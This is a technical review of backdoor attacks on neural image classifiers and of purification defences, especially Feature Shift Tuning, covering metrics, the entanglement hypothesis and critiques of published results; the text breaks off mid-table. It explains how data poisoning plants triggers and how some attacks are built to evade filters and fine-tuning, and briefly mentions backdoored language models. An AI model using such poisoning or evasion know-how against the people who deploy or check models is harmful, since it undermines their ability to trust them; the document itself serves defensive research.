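# Feature-shift and disentanglement methods for removing backdoors from neural networks, and what they cost

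## Backdoored classifiers and how purification is judged

A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary ("clean") pictures correctly but assigns any picture containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a target class that an attacker chose beforehand. Purification means changing the classifier after training so that the trigger stops working while clean pictures still get the right labels. Some purification methods push the classifier's weights away from the values the attack left. Others try to separate the trigger's effect from the features the classifier uses on clean pictures.

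Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the example of a street-sign classifier. An attacker adds a sticker to some of the training photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The share of the training set that the attacker altered is called the poisoning rate. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over all the labelled photographs, including the altered ones. The altered stop signs differ from the others only by the sticker, so the easiest way to fit both groups is to respond to the sticker. The trained network classifies clean signs normally but classifies stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

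A buyer who tests this network on held-out photographs will see only normal behaviour, because none of those photographs carries the sticker. Gu and colleagues tested this kind of attack by backdooring a network for handwritten digits 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. On clean digits, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On digits with the trigger, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their street-sign network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

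### Feature extractor and head

Most methods in this area treat the network as two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The notation here follows *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023). The feature extractor, φ(θ; x), is everything before the last linear layer. It has weights θ and turns an image x into a list of numbers, called features. The head is the last linear layer, with weights w. It has one list of weights per class and multiplies each list with the features to get the class scores, wᵀφ(θ; x). The network picks the class with the highest score. The original head, w_ori, is the head of the backdoored model before purification.

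A toy version of the street-sign classifier shows how a trigger changes these quantities. It has two classes, "stop" and "speed limit", and three features. The first feature measures how much the sign looks like a red octagon, the second measures how much it looks like a round sign with digits, and the third responds only to the sticker. The head weights are (1, 0, 0) for "stop" and (0, 1, 4) for "speed limit".

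- A clean stop sign has features (3, 1, 0). "Stop" scores 3 and "speed limit" scores 1.
- The same sign with the sticker has features (3, 1, 1). "Stop" still scores 3, but "speed limit" now scores 1 + 4 = 5.

The decision boundary lies where the two scores are equal. The sticker moved the sign from 2 points on one side of the boundary to 2 points on the other, although the sign looks as octagonal as before. The weight of 4 caused this shift. On a clean picture that weight is multiplied by zero, so setting it to 0 or 400 would not change any clean prediction, and a test on clean pictures cannot reveal it.

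The defender can repair this toy network either by changing the 4 in the head to 0 or by changing the extractor so that the sticker no longer raises the third feature. A change in the extractor's output is called a feature shift.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their street-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. But a trigger can also move an image's features toward those of real members of the target class. If the sticker changed an image's features from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), and real speed-limit signs also had features (1, 3, 0), no setting of the head could tell the two apart, and only a feature shift would help.

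### The attacks used in the tests

Tests of purification methods draw on a fairly stable set of eight attacks.

BadNets (from the paper of that name) stamps a small fixed patch onto the image. Blended (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017) faintly mixes in a second picture or pattern. SIG (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, 2019) adds a weak sinusoidal ripple to images of the target class. The label-consistent attack (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019) puts its patch on correctly labelled images whose real content the attacker has made harder to recognise. The Input-aware attack (Nguyen and Tran, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020) uses a generator network to make a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image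 does not work on another. SSBA (Li, Li and colleagues, *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, 2020) hides a short string in each image as invisible noise. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, *WaNet*, 2021) bends the image slightly with a smooth warp, without adding any content. The low-frequency attack (*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, 2021) uses a smooth pattern that leaves no high-frequency artefacts.

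Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, sort them like this:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Labels of altered images | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | changed | visible, same for every image |
| Blended | data | changed | faint, same for every image |
| Low-frequency | data | changed | faint, same for every image |
| SSBA | data | changed | faint, differs by image |
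| SIG | data | kept | faint, same for every image |
| Label-consistent | data | kept | visible, same for every image |
| Input-aware | data and training | changed | visible, differs by image |
| WaNet | data and training | changed | faint, differs by image |

(WaNet applies one fixed warp to all images, but the resulting change in the pixels depends on the image, hence its place in the last row.)

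The second column separates data poisoning from control of training. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add examples to the training set. In 2017, Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 examples in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 for a success rate above 90%. An attacker who controls training runs the whole process and hands over the finished network. WaNet, for example, also trains the network on wrongly warped images with correct labels, so that only the exact warp triggers the backdoor. Min and colleagues concentrate on data poisoning, which they consider the more practical threat because it assumes less about the attacker.

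The third column separates dirty-label attacks, which change the labels of the altered images, from clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged. Wrong labels make an attack easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how well they fitted their labels. The 300 images that fitted worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled. A clean-label attack leaves no wrong labels to find, but it is harder to carry out, because a network shown a bird labelled "bird" can learn from the bird and ignore the trigger. In the digit experiments of Barni and colleagues, success fell quickly once the attacker altered less than a fifth of the target class.

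A clean-label attack also cannot poison more images than the target class contains. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images divided equally among ten classes, so the poisoning rate can be at most 10%. This is also the usual rate in the tests. At that rate SIG marks every training image of the target class, and the network never sees the class without the ripple. Barni and colleagues had warned that a network in this position would stop learning the real features of the class. The tests in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) support this. The SIG model starts with a clean accuracy of 84.48%, against 90.67% to 93.47% for the models from six other attacks. A purification method applied to the SIG model therefore has to repair this loss of accuracy as well as remove the backdoor.

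All eight attacks date from 2017 to 2021. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers still test most often on BadNets and Blended, rarely use clean-label attacks, and test few defences against recent attacks. Success against these eight attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a newer one.

### What the defender has to work with

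Defences can act at three stages, each requiring a different kind of access. Data filtering looks for poisoned examples and removes them before training, as in Turner and colleagues' ranking experiment. Robust training changes the training procedure to keep any poisoned data from leaving a backdoor in the network. One such method, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), relies on the fact that networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It picks out examples with suspiciously low early losses, then makes the network unlearn them. Purification works on a finished model.

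Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed are applied after training and 33% during training; filtering methods are rare. They consider this lopsided because a post-training defence starts from an attack that has already succeeded. The criticism is fair for people who train their own models, but someone who downloads a finished network has no access to the training data or the training run, and can only purify the network or discard it. Min and colleagues add that robust training makes large models considerably more expensive to train.

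Wei and colleagues set out the usual assumptions about this defender. The defender can read and change every weight in the model, which may or may not contain a backdoor. The defender also has a small set of trusted examples, called the clean tuning set, which is typically 5% as large as the original training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

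The most questionable assumption is that the defender has a clean tuning set. Wei and colleagues suggest buying the data, collecting it online, cleaning an existing dataset or producing images with a generative model. Abad and colleagues find it unrealistic to assume that people who download models have clean training data, and prefer defences that use new examples of the same kind.

Researchers can measure how well a purification worked because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender in the field has no triggered images, and so must rely on performance on clean data alone to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop. Published tables tend to obscure this difference.

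Further training on clean data does not necessarily purify a network. In 2017 Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American street signs and adapted it to Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. They retrained all the fully connected layers from scratch on clean images and left the earlier convolutional layers unchanged. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, lost only 2.5 percentage points when the trigger was added, which shows that part of the backdoor had survived in the convolutional layers.

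### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and the combined rating

Two numbers carry most of the comparisons. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. In the definition of Turner and colleagues, with T(x) for the image x after the trigger goes on,

ASR = P( model assigns T(x) to the target class | the true class of x is not the target class ).

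The condition after the bar excludes test images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a ten-class model with no backdoor and 93% accuracy would have an ASR of about 9%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class and the model classifies most of them correctly. With the condition, the same model would score a little under 1% if its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes. An ASR of around 1% after purification is therefore about as low as can be expected, and differences below that level mean little.

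A defence can always buy a lower ASR with a lower accuracy, so Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proposed a single score for the trade, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = ( max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

Both falls are fractions, measured from the backdoored model to the purified one. For example, Wei and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning (further training on the clean tuning set) against BadNets on CIFAR-10 reduced the ASR from 95.03% to 1.48%, a fall of 0.9355, and clean accuracy from 91.32% to 89.96%, a fall of 0.0136. The rating is (0.9355 − 0.0136 + 1)/2 = 0.961, which the tables print as 96.1.

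A method that changes nothing scores 50 on this scale, so fine-tuning's 51.56 against Blended in the same tests is a failure, because the ASR was still 96.11%. The scale also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few users would accept. In the 2023 tests of Zhu and colleagues, ABL removed the BadNets backdoor completely and scored 91.03, even though its accuracy ended nearly 12 points below the backdoored model's. Because of the max terms, a gain in accuracy adds nothing to the score.

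The highest possible DER depends on the attack's ASR before any defence. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant of BadNets in which the trigger moves every class to the next one. Its initial ASR was only 74.42%, so even a perfect repair would score at most 87.21. Their own method cut the ASR to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy, but its DER of 86.69 was still lower than ABL's on the ordinary BadNets model, where ABL lost more accuracy. The DER is therefore useful for ranking defences against the same backdoored model, but accuracy and ASR are better read separately when comparing results across attacks.

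## Entangled features and the failure of ordinary fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others, and in 2023 Min and colleagues traced the difference to the poisoning rate. In their tests, it worked when the attacker had altered at least a tenth of the training images and mostly failed below that. They attributed the failures to entanglement, meaning that when triggered images are rare, the network gives them much the same features as clean images of the target class, so retraining the head cannot separate the two. The results are fairly clear, but the explanation is harder to establish.

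### Fine-tuning at five poisoning rates

Min and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack. The poisoning rates were 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, though the label-consistent attack cannot exceed 10%. They then tuned each model on clean images, separately testing full fine-tuning, which updates the extractor and head together, and linear probing, which updates only the head. They tried several learning rates for each method and focused on settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%.

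At poisoning rates of 10% and above, linear probing cut the ASR to below 5% for every attack and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did better than full fine-tuning on both measures. For the label-consistent attack, a rate of 5% was high enough. Below these rates, both methods failed. At 1% and 0.5%, linear probing left the BadNets trigger working on 100% of images. The one apparent success was against SSBA at 0.5%, where full fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 12.69%, but from a starting value of only 50.20%. The results followed the same pattern on two larger networks and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

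### What entanglement means

Entanglement is the overlap between the features of triggered images whose true class is not the target class, φ(θ; T(x)), and the features of clean images of the target class, φ(θ; x). Because the head is linear, purification depends on whether a flat boundary in feature space can separate the two sets. There is no entanglement if the best such boundary puts every image on the correct side, and entanglement is complete if it does no better than chance. Min and colleagues judge the overlap from plots and do not compute a measure of this kind.

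The trigger and the clean task can share neurons without being entangled. Suppose that in the toy street-sign network the sticker raised the second feature instead of the third, so that a stop sign with the sticker had features (3, 5, 0). A real speed-limit sign has features (1, 3, 0), so the second feature serves both the trigger and the recognition of real speed-limit signs. The original head scores the stickered sign 3 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit". The defender can fix this by changing the head's "stop" weights from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0). The stickered sign is then classified as "stop", by 6 to 5, and the real speed-limit sign is still classified correctly, by 3 to 2.

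A backdoor can also be hard to remove when it shares neurons with clean classification. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained models in which the trigger worked on images of only one class, so the network had to combine the trigger with ordinary features of that class. They expected this to make the backdoor share more neurons with clean classification. For the worst of three class pairs, two repair methods left a patch trigger with attack success rates of 50% and 43%.

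Wei and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning to the model's weights. In their account, clean and backdoor behaviour share a region of low loss, so training on clean images does not push the model away from weights that also keep the trigger working. This differs from entanglement because it can happen even when the model's features separate perfectly.

### FE-tuning and FT-init

If entanglement is the obstacle, forcing the extractor to change its features should work where linear probing fails. Min and colleagues first froze the original head and tuned only the extractor, but the features changed too little, which they attributed to the old head constraining them. They then tried two variants that reinitialize the head with random weights.

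FE-tuning freezes a random head and trains only the extractor. The head gives each class an arbitrary direction in feature space, so the extractor has to move the features of every class to match. FT-init also starts with a random head but trains it together with the extractor. The head can then adapt to the existing features, so the extractor needs to change less.

The table gives averages over eight settings, the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

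| Method | Head at the start | What is trained | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | original | nothing | 94.68 | 89.94 |
| Linear probing | original | head | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| Full fine-tuning | original | head and extractor | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| FT-init | random | head and extractor | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| FE-tuning | random | extractor | 91.81 | 15.11 |

FE-tuning's ASR is 75.80 points below that of linear probing, and FT-init's is 21.76 points below that of full fine-tuning. (The text of the paper gives 77.70 and 35.61, which do not match its own table.)

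FE-tuning brought the ASR of BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 9% at both poisoning rates. It did much worse against the label-consistent attack, with an ASR of 64.97% at 1% poisoning and 22.22% at 0.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.87 points, compared with 1.04 for FT-init. Min and colleagues designed their main method, Feature Shift Tuning, to get the benefit of FE-tuning while losing less accuracy.

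Neither variant was reliable on other data. On GTSRB, the average ASR was 43.87% after FE-tuning and 67.04% after FT-init, and the Blended trigger still had an ASR of 96.10% after FE-tuning when the poisoning rate was 5%. But with a large pre-trained network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FT-init alone cut the average ASR to 1.90%. FE-tuning cut it to 0.01%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.22% to 71.51%.

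### The argument from plots

The case for entanglement as the cause runs like this:

1. At a high poisoning rate, triggered images and clean images of the target class have separable features. At a low rate their features overlap.
2. Linear probing cannot remove a backdoor when the features overlap, and full fine-tuning changes the features too little to pull them apart.
3. FE-tuning pulls the features apart, and it removes the backdoor.
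4. Overlap is therefore the reason that ordinary fine-tuning fails at low rates.

The direct evidence that overlap depends on the poisoning rate comes from two plots by Min and colleagues. They compared a model with the Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate to another at 1%, plotting each model's features for half of the CIFAR-10 test set. They used t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a page and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. At 10%, the triggered images form their own cluster, while at 1% they are mixed in with clean images of the target class.

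t-SNE is a poor tool for this question. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that one cannot always infer the strength of clusters, or how far away outliers are, from a t-SNE plot. The reason lies in how t-SNE weighs neighbours. It gives a neighbour at distance d the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and divides by the sum of the weights of all the other points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, and the division cancels it. Two data sets can therefore produce identical plots even though one has strong clusters and the other has almost none.

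A t-SNE plot can also make separate clusters look entangled. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents data with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show under a range of settings. Bergam and colleagues give an example from 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, kept most of them apart. The plots of the Blended models may still be right, but they need checking against distances in the full feature space.

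### Whether triggered and clean images have to separate

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) made such measurements in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Several data-filtering defences depend on the latent-separability assumption, which is that, in the features of a backdoored model, the training images labelled as the target class form two clusters, one poisoned and one clean, while the images of any other class form only one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows a defence relies on separability can try to violate that assumption.

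Qi and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well poisoned images separate from clean ones. Each point scores (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The scores are averaged over all points, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. They altered 150 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.3%, which is below the lowest rate in the fine-tuning experiment. BadNets scored 0.47, the label-consistent attack 0.40, SSBA 0.39 and Blended 0.26. SPECTRE, a filter designed to detect the poisoned cluster, found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each case and discarded 0.2% of the clean ones. With only 50 Blended images, it found 84% of them.

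A low poisoning rate is therefore not enough to produce entanglement. The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Qi and colleagues used a different network and measured training images, whereas Min and colleagues plotted test images, and a network may separate its own training images better than new ones. But Blended was also the least separable of the six ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues measured, and it is the only attack in Min and colleagues' plots, which are meant to explain all four attacks.

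An attacker can reduce the separation deliberately. Qi and colleagues built two attacks in which some triggered training images keep their correct labels, so that the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. The training triggers are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. The silhouette scores fell to 0.11 and 0.09, and SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poisoned images in one case and none in the other. The best linear boundary still showed some difference between poisoned and clean features. The filters began to catch poisoned images again when their number rose to 1,000, which fits the idea that adding poisoned images increases the separation.

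Together, these measurements and the fine-tuning results raise a problem for the entanglement hypothesis. BadNets was the most separable attack, yet full fine-tuning left its ASR at 99% or more at both low poisoning rates, while Blended, the least separable of the ordinary attacks, fell to 76% to 82%. Min and colleagues also tested the version of Blended designed to suppress separation, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. FT-init left its ASR at 48.67% and FE-tuning at 10.34%, close to the 49.80% and 6.48% for ordinary Blended at 0.5%. Comparisons between different networks are rough, but if overlap were the main obstacle, the attack designed to increase it should have been clearly harder to remove.

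Zhang and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on the angle between the gradients of the clean and backdoor tasks. This angle measures how much training on one task interferes with the other, so it does not test feature overlap directly. For each of three triggers, it changed by less than four degrees between poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. At 1%, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which combine fine-tuning with other steps, cut the ASR to below 6% for all three triggers. They also reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 to 6.1 points, to 88% to 91%, which is below the level that Min and colleagues considered satisfactory. Some of the failure at low poisoning rates may therefore depend on how much accuracy the defender is willing to give up.

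### Why separable features are not enough

Linear probing can fail even when triggered and clean features are perfectly separable. For a clean image x, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let y_k be 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the head's weights for class k is

average over the clean tuning set of (p_k − y_k) φ(θ; x).

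Each step of linear probing therefore adds some combination of clean features to the weights. If a direction in feature space is absent from all the clean images, the weights never change in that direction. In the original toy network, the third feature perfectly separates stickered signs from clean ones. Because it is zero on every clean image, linear probing would leave its weight at 4.

So the separate cluster in the 10% plot is at most part of the reason linear probing worked at that rate. The clean images must also have had some component along the trigger's direction, which a t-SNE plot cannot show.

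*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a real case in which fine-tuning failed although the features were separable, in language models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. A linear classifier perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones at poisoning rates as low as 1%. Fine-tuning at standard learning rates on 9,000 clean examples for 25 epochs (passes through the data) left the ASR at 99% or more. Only a higher learning rate combined with strong weight decay fully removed the backdoor. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step, including those that clean examples never use, so the result fits the toy example. But it does not show that image classifiers, which are a different kind of model, fail for the same reason.

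### What the two variants change

FE-tuning changes much more than the overlap. It discards the old head, including any weights that served the trigger, and retrains the extractor to fit a new head. This probably also moves the extractor's weights far from where they started, so Wei and colleagues' low-loss explanation would also predict its success.

The most informative comparison is between FT-init and FE-tuning. Both start from a random head and train for 100 epochs at the same initial learning rate, but FE-tuning freezes the head, which lowered the average ASR from 52.60% to 15.11%. This is good evidence that training only the extractor helps, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from less overlap. The comparison between full fine-tuning and FT-init is less controlled, because Min and colleagues tried learning rates up to three times higher for full fine-tuning.

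The plots after tuning do not show whether separating the features removes the backdoor or results from its removal. For Blended at 1%, the triggered images still look tangled with the target class after full fine-tuning and after FT-init, although the ASR fell from 98.12% to 82.36% and 61.23% respectively. They form a separate cluster only after FE-tuning, at an ASR of 8.50%. Some separation is bound to appear once a backdoor is gone, because a linear head can assign clean images of the target class to that class and triggered images to other classes only if their features differ enough for the head to tell them apart.

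A stronger test would measure linear separability before any tuning, at several poisoning rates for each attack, and check whether it predicts which models linear probing can repair. Min and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and tested the repair, but they judged separability from plots. Qi and colleagues measured separability but tested filters instead of fine-tuning.

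## Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) to improve on FE-tuning. FST also starts from a random head, but it trains the head together with the extractor and adds a penalty for similarity to the original head. Training lets the head adapt to clean images, while the penalty discourages a return to the original weights, which responded to the trigger.

### The objective and the algorithm

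FST looks for extractor weights θ and head weights w that minimise

average over the clean tuning set of L(x, y; θ, w) + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖.

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The inner product ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is the sum, over all classes and features, of each weight in the new head times the corresponding weight in the original head. It is positive when the two heads point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖w‖ is the length of the new head, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

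Because the two heads have the same length,

‖w − w_ori‖² = 2‖w_ori‖² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩,

so reducing the inner product is the same thing as increasing the distance between the heads. The penalty is lowest at w = −w_ori, where it equals −α‖w_ori‖².

The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Keep the extractor of the backdoored model. Record w_ori and its length.
2. Replace the head with random weights.
3. Draw a batch of images from the clean tuning set and compute the gradients. The extractor's gradient comes from the cross-entropy alone. The head's gradient is that of the cross-entropy plus α·w_ori.
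4. Move the extractor and the head a small step against their gradients.
5. Multiply the head by ‖w_ori‖/‖w‖, which restores its original length.
6. Return to step 3, for about 10 epochs in total.

Without the rescaling in step 5, the objective would generally have no minimum. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class changes every class score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities and the cross-entropy stay the same. But the penalty changes by α⟨v, s⟩, where s is the sum of the original head's weight vectors over all classes. If s is nonzero, setting v = −c·s and increasing c makes the penalty, and so the objective, as negative as we like.

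### One step of the penalty

Take a head with only two weights and ignore the cross-entropy. Let w_ori = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the current head be w = (1, 0). The inner product is 0.60. With α = 0.2, the gradient of the penalty is 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16). With a learning rate of 0.5, the step gives

(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.12, 0.16) = (0.94, −0.08).

Dividing this vector by its length, 0.943, gives about (0.996, −0.085), whose inner product with w_ori is 0.53. Repeating this update would turn the head until it reached (−0.6, −0.8). In real training, the cross-entropy loss stops it earlier because the head also has to classify the clean images.

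The extractor's weights θ do not appear in α⟨w, w_ori⟩, so the penalty has no gradient in θ. It affects the features only through the changed head. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k,

where w_k is the head's list of weights for class k, and p_k and y_k mean the same as in the gradient for linear probing. A step against this gradient moves the image's features toward the weights of its true class and away from the weights of the other classes. Once the penalty has turned those weights, the features move in a different direction too. On the very first step, FST and FT-init would give the extractor exactly the same gradient if they started from the same random head.

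### The argument for the penalty, and its gaps

Min and colleagues' argument for FST depends on three assumptions, none of which holds in general. They assume that the original head can serve as a proxy for the trigger's features, that a head unlike the original forces the extractor to change its features, and that the changed features separate triggered images from clean ones.

The original head is a useful stand-in because the defender has it but does not have the trigger. It works well in the toy street-sign network, where the original "speed limit" weights are (0, 1, 4) and the 4 belongs to a feature that responds only to the sticker. The penalty's gradient on these weights is α(0, 1, 4), so each step lowers the sticker's weight four times as much as the weight for round signs with digits. Clean images raise the second weight again but have no effect on the third, which is why linear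 probing could not change it. Starting from a random head, the penalty would tend to make the sticker's weight negative, so the sticker would count against "speed limit".

But w_ori also contains everything the network learned about clean images, and the penalty does not distinguish this from the backdoor. In the other version of the toy network, the sticker raises the second feature and the third is always zero, so a stop sign with the sticker has features (3, 5, 0). If the "speed limit" weights change from (0, 1, 4) to (0, 1, −4) and the "stop" weights stay at (1, 0, 0), the head keeps its length, but its inner product with the original head drops from 18 to −14, close to the minimum of −18. The stickered sign still scores 3 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit", because the only weight that changed multiplies a feature that is zero for every image.

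That example also shows that a very different head does not force the features to shift, since the extractor did not change at all. The features can also shift without any useful result. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known property of neural networks called permutation invariance. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, does not change the network's output for any input.

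Reordering the features in the first toy network so that the sticker comes first, the octagon second and the digit third gives every image a new list of features. The head, reordered to match, has weights (0, 1, 0) for "stop" and (4, 0, 1) for "speed limit", and its inner product with the original head is 4 instead of 18. A stop sign with the sticker now has features (1, 3, 1) but still scores 3 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit". Peng and colleagues build such a rearranged copy of the backdoored model as a starting point for their own defence, and the copy still has the backdoor until further training removes it.

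FST is unlikely to produce a complete rearrangement of this kind, because it starts from the original extractor, takes small steps, and would have to reorder the features and the head together. A milder, practical concern is that some of the distance the penalty creates may be useless, and the defender cannot tell how much from the size of ⟨w, w_ori⟩.

The hardest step to defend is the claim that changing the features separates those of triggered images from those of clean ones, because the tuning set contains only clean images. Tuning lowers the cross-entropy on those images, and no term in the objective uses triggered images, so their features change only as a side effect of tuning on the clean ones.

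Even so, the side effect was often large enough in the 2023 tests. Min and colleagues tried FST on an attack that trains the backdoored classifier against a second network to make the features of triggered and clean images alike. They tested two triggers at three poisoning rates on CIFAR-10. FST lowered the ASR from between 58.83% and 99.54% to 0.73% or less in all six cases, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2.34 points. These results are better evidence than their t-SNE plots of the features after FST.

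They also tested the two attacks that Qi and colleagues had designed to suppress separation, and varied the number of triggered training images that keep their correct labels. For the patch version, increasing the number of these images from 150 to 450 raised the ASR after FST from 0.28% to 5.42%, even though the ASR before purification fell from 96.77% to 54.23%. This increase would be expected if less separable features were harder to repair. For the blended version, the ASR after FST stayed between 0.78% and 1.39% with no trend.

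A more recent attack did survive FST. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) trained a generator to place triggered images where clean images are rare, on the theory that fine-tuning on clean images provides little corrective gradient there. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack's ASR after FST was 60.18% to 87.80%, depending on the poisoning rate. The theory fits the gap in the argument for FST, because changing the features of clean images need not have much effect on triggered images that are far from all the clean ones.

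However, it is unclear how closely Wang and colleagues followed the original method. Their main text wrongly describes FST as having a "sharpness-aware objective", and their appendix wrongly describes it as a sparse method that weights parameters by Fisher information. Two of their FST results for BadNets on GTSRB also match the CIFAR-10 results exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. It is plausible that their attack survives FST, but this needs a cleaner test.

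A very low ASR does not show that the trigger's features are gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained purified models on 1,000 images, a few of them triggered. Models purified with FST regained about 85% ASR on average, while models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one as quickly. FST had evidently left something in the features that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

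### What each part of the method contributes

With α = 0, FST is FT-init with a head of fixed length. As Min and colleagues raised α from 0, the ASR fell quickly and clean accuracy declined slowly, so a range of values worked well for both. Because the defender cannot measure the ASR, Min and colleagues (2024) described a practical rule of choosing an α that keeps clean accuracy above a preset threshold, such as 92%. This protects against an α that is too large, but the defender could still choose one that is too small without knowing it.

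The norm constraint mainly affected the speed and stability of convergence. Min and colleagues ran FST with and without it on CIFAR-10, against several attacks at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and for different numbers of epochs. FST settled at a low ASR within a few epochs with the constraint, but converged more slowly and less steadily without it. One might expect this, since an unconstrained head can keep lowering the objective by increasing the norm of its weights.

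The usual clean tuning set for CIFAR-10 is 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images. FST still suppressed the backdoors with the smallest set tested, which had 50 images, an average of five per class, but it lost more clean accuracy. The penalty may help FST work with so little data, because the penalty's gradient, α·w_ori, comes from the original head and does not depend on the tuning images.

The results for VGG19-BN, an older type of image network, show how much the method depends on where the "head" begins. Most of the other networks in the tests have a single linear layer at the end, while VGG19-BN has several. FST at first did worse on it, and Min and colleagues suspected that a penalty on the last layer was not enough. They replaced α⟨w, w_ori⟩ with

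α Σ_i ⟨w_i, w_i,ori⟩,

where i runs over all the linear layers at the end of the network. This clearly improved the results without lowering clean accuracy any further.

The extended version reduced the average ASR on VGG19-BN from 90.13% to 6.18% across 16 attack settings, while clean accuracy fell from 91.53% to 87.15%. The paper's text reports a loss of less than 3.5 points, but the averages in its table differ by 4.38. A few backdoors remained, with ASRs of 18.28% for SIG at a 1% poisoning rate, 13.09% for the label-consistent attack at 0.5%, and 45.44% for the blended attack designed to suppress separation. FST had reduced the ASR of that blended attack to 1.37% on ResNet-18.

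The need for this change casts some doubt on the idea that the original head represents the trigger. In VGG19-BN, earlier linear layers evidently carried enough of the backdoor that moving the last layer away from its old weights did not remove it. A defender who applies FST to a new architecture has to decide which layers to penalise.

### What the penalty adds to a random head

FT-init already discards the original head, so the penalty is justified only if it improves on FT-init. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The 2023 results are from Min and colleagues. The 2026 results are from Wang and colleagues and cover BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. Both groups used the Swin Transformer, a large image network, for the datasets with more classes.

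| Network and data | Test | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 34.86 | 14.30 | 2.68 |
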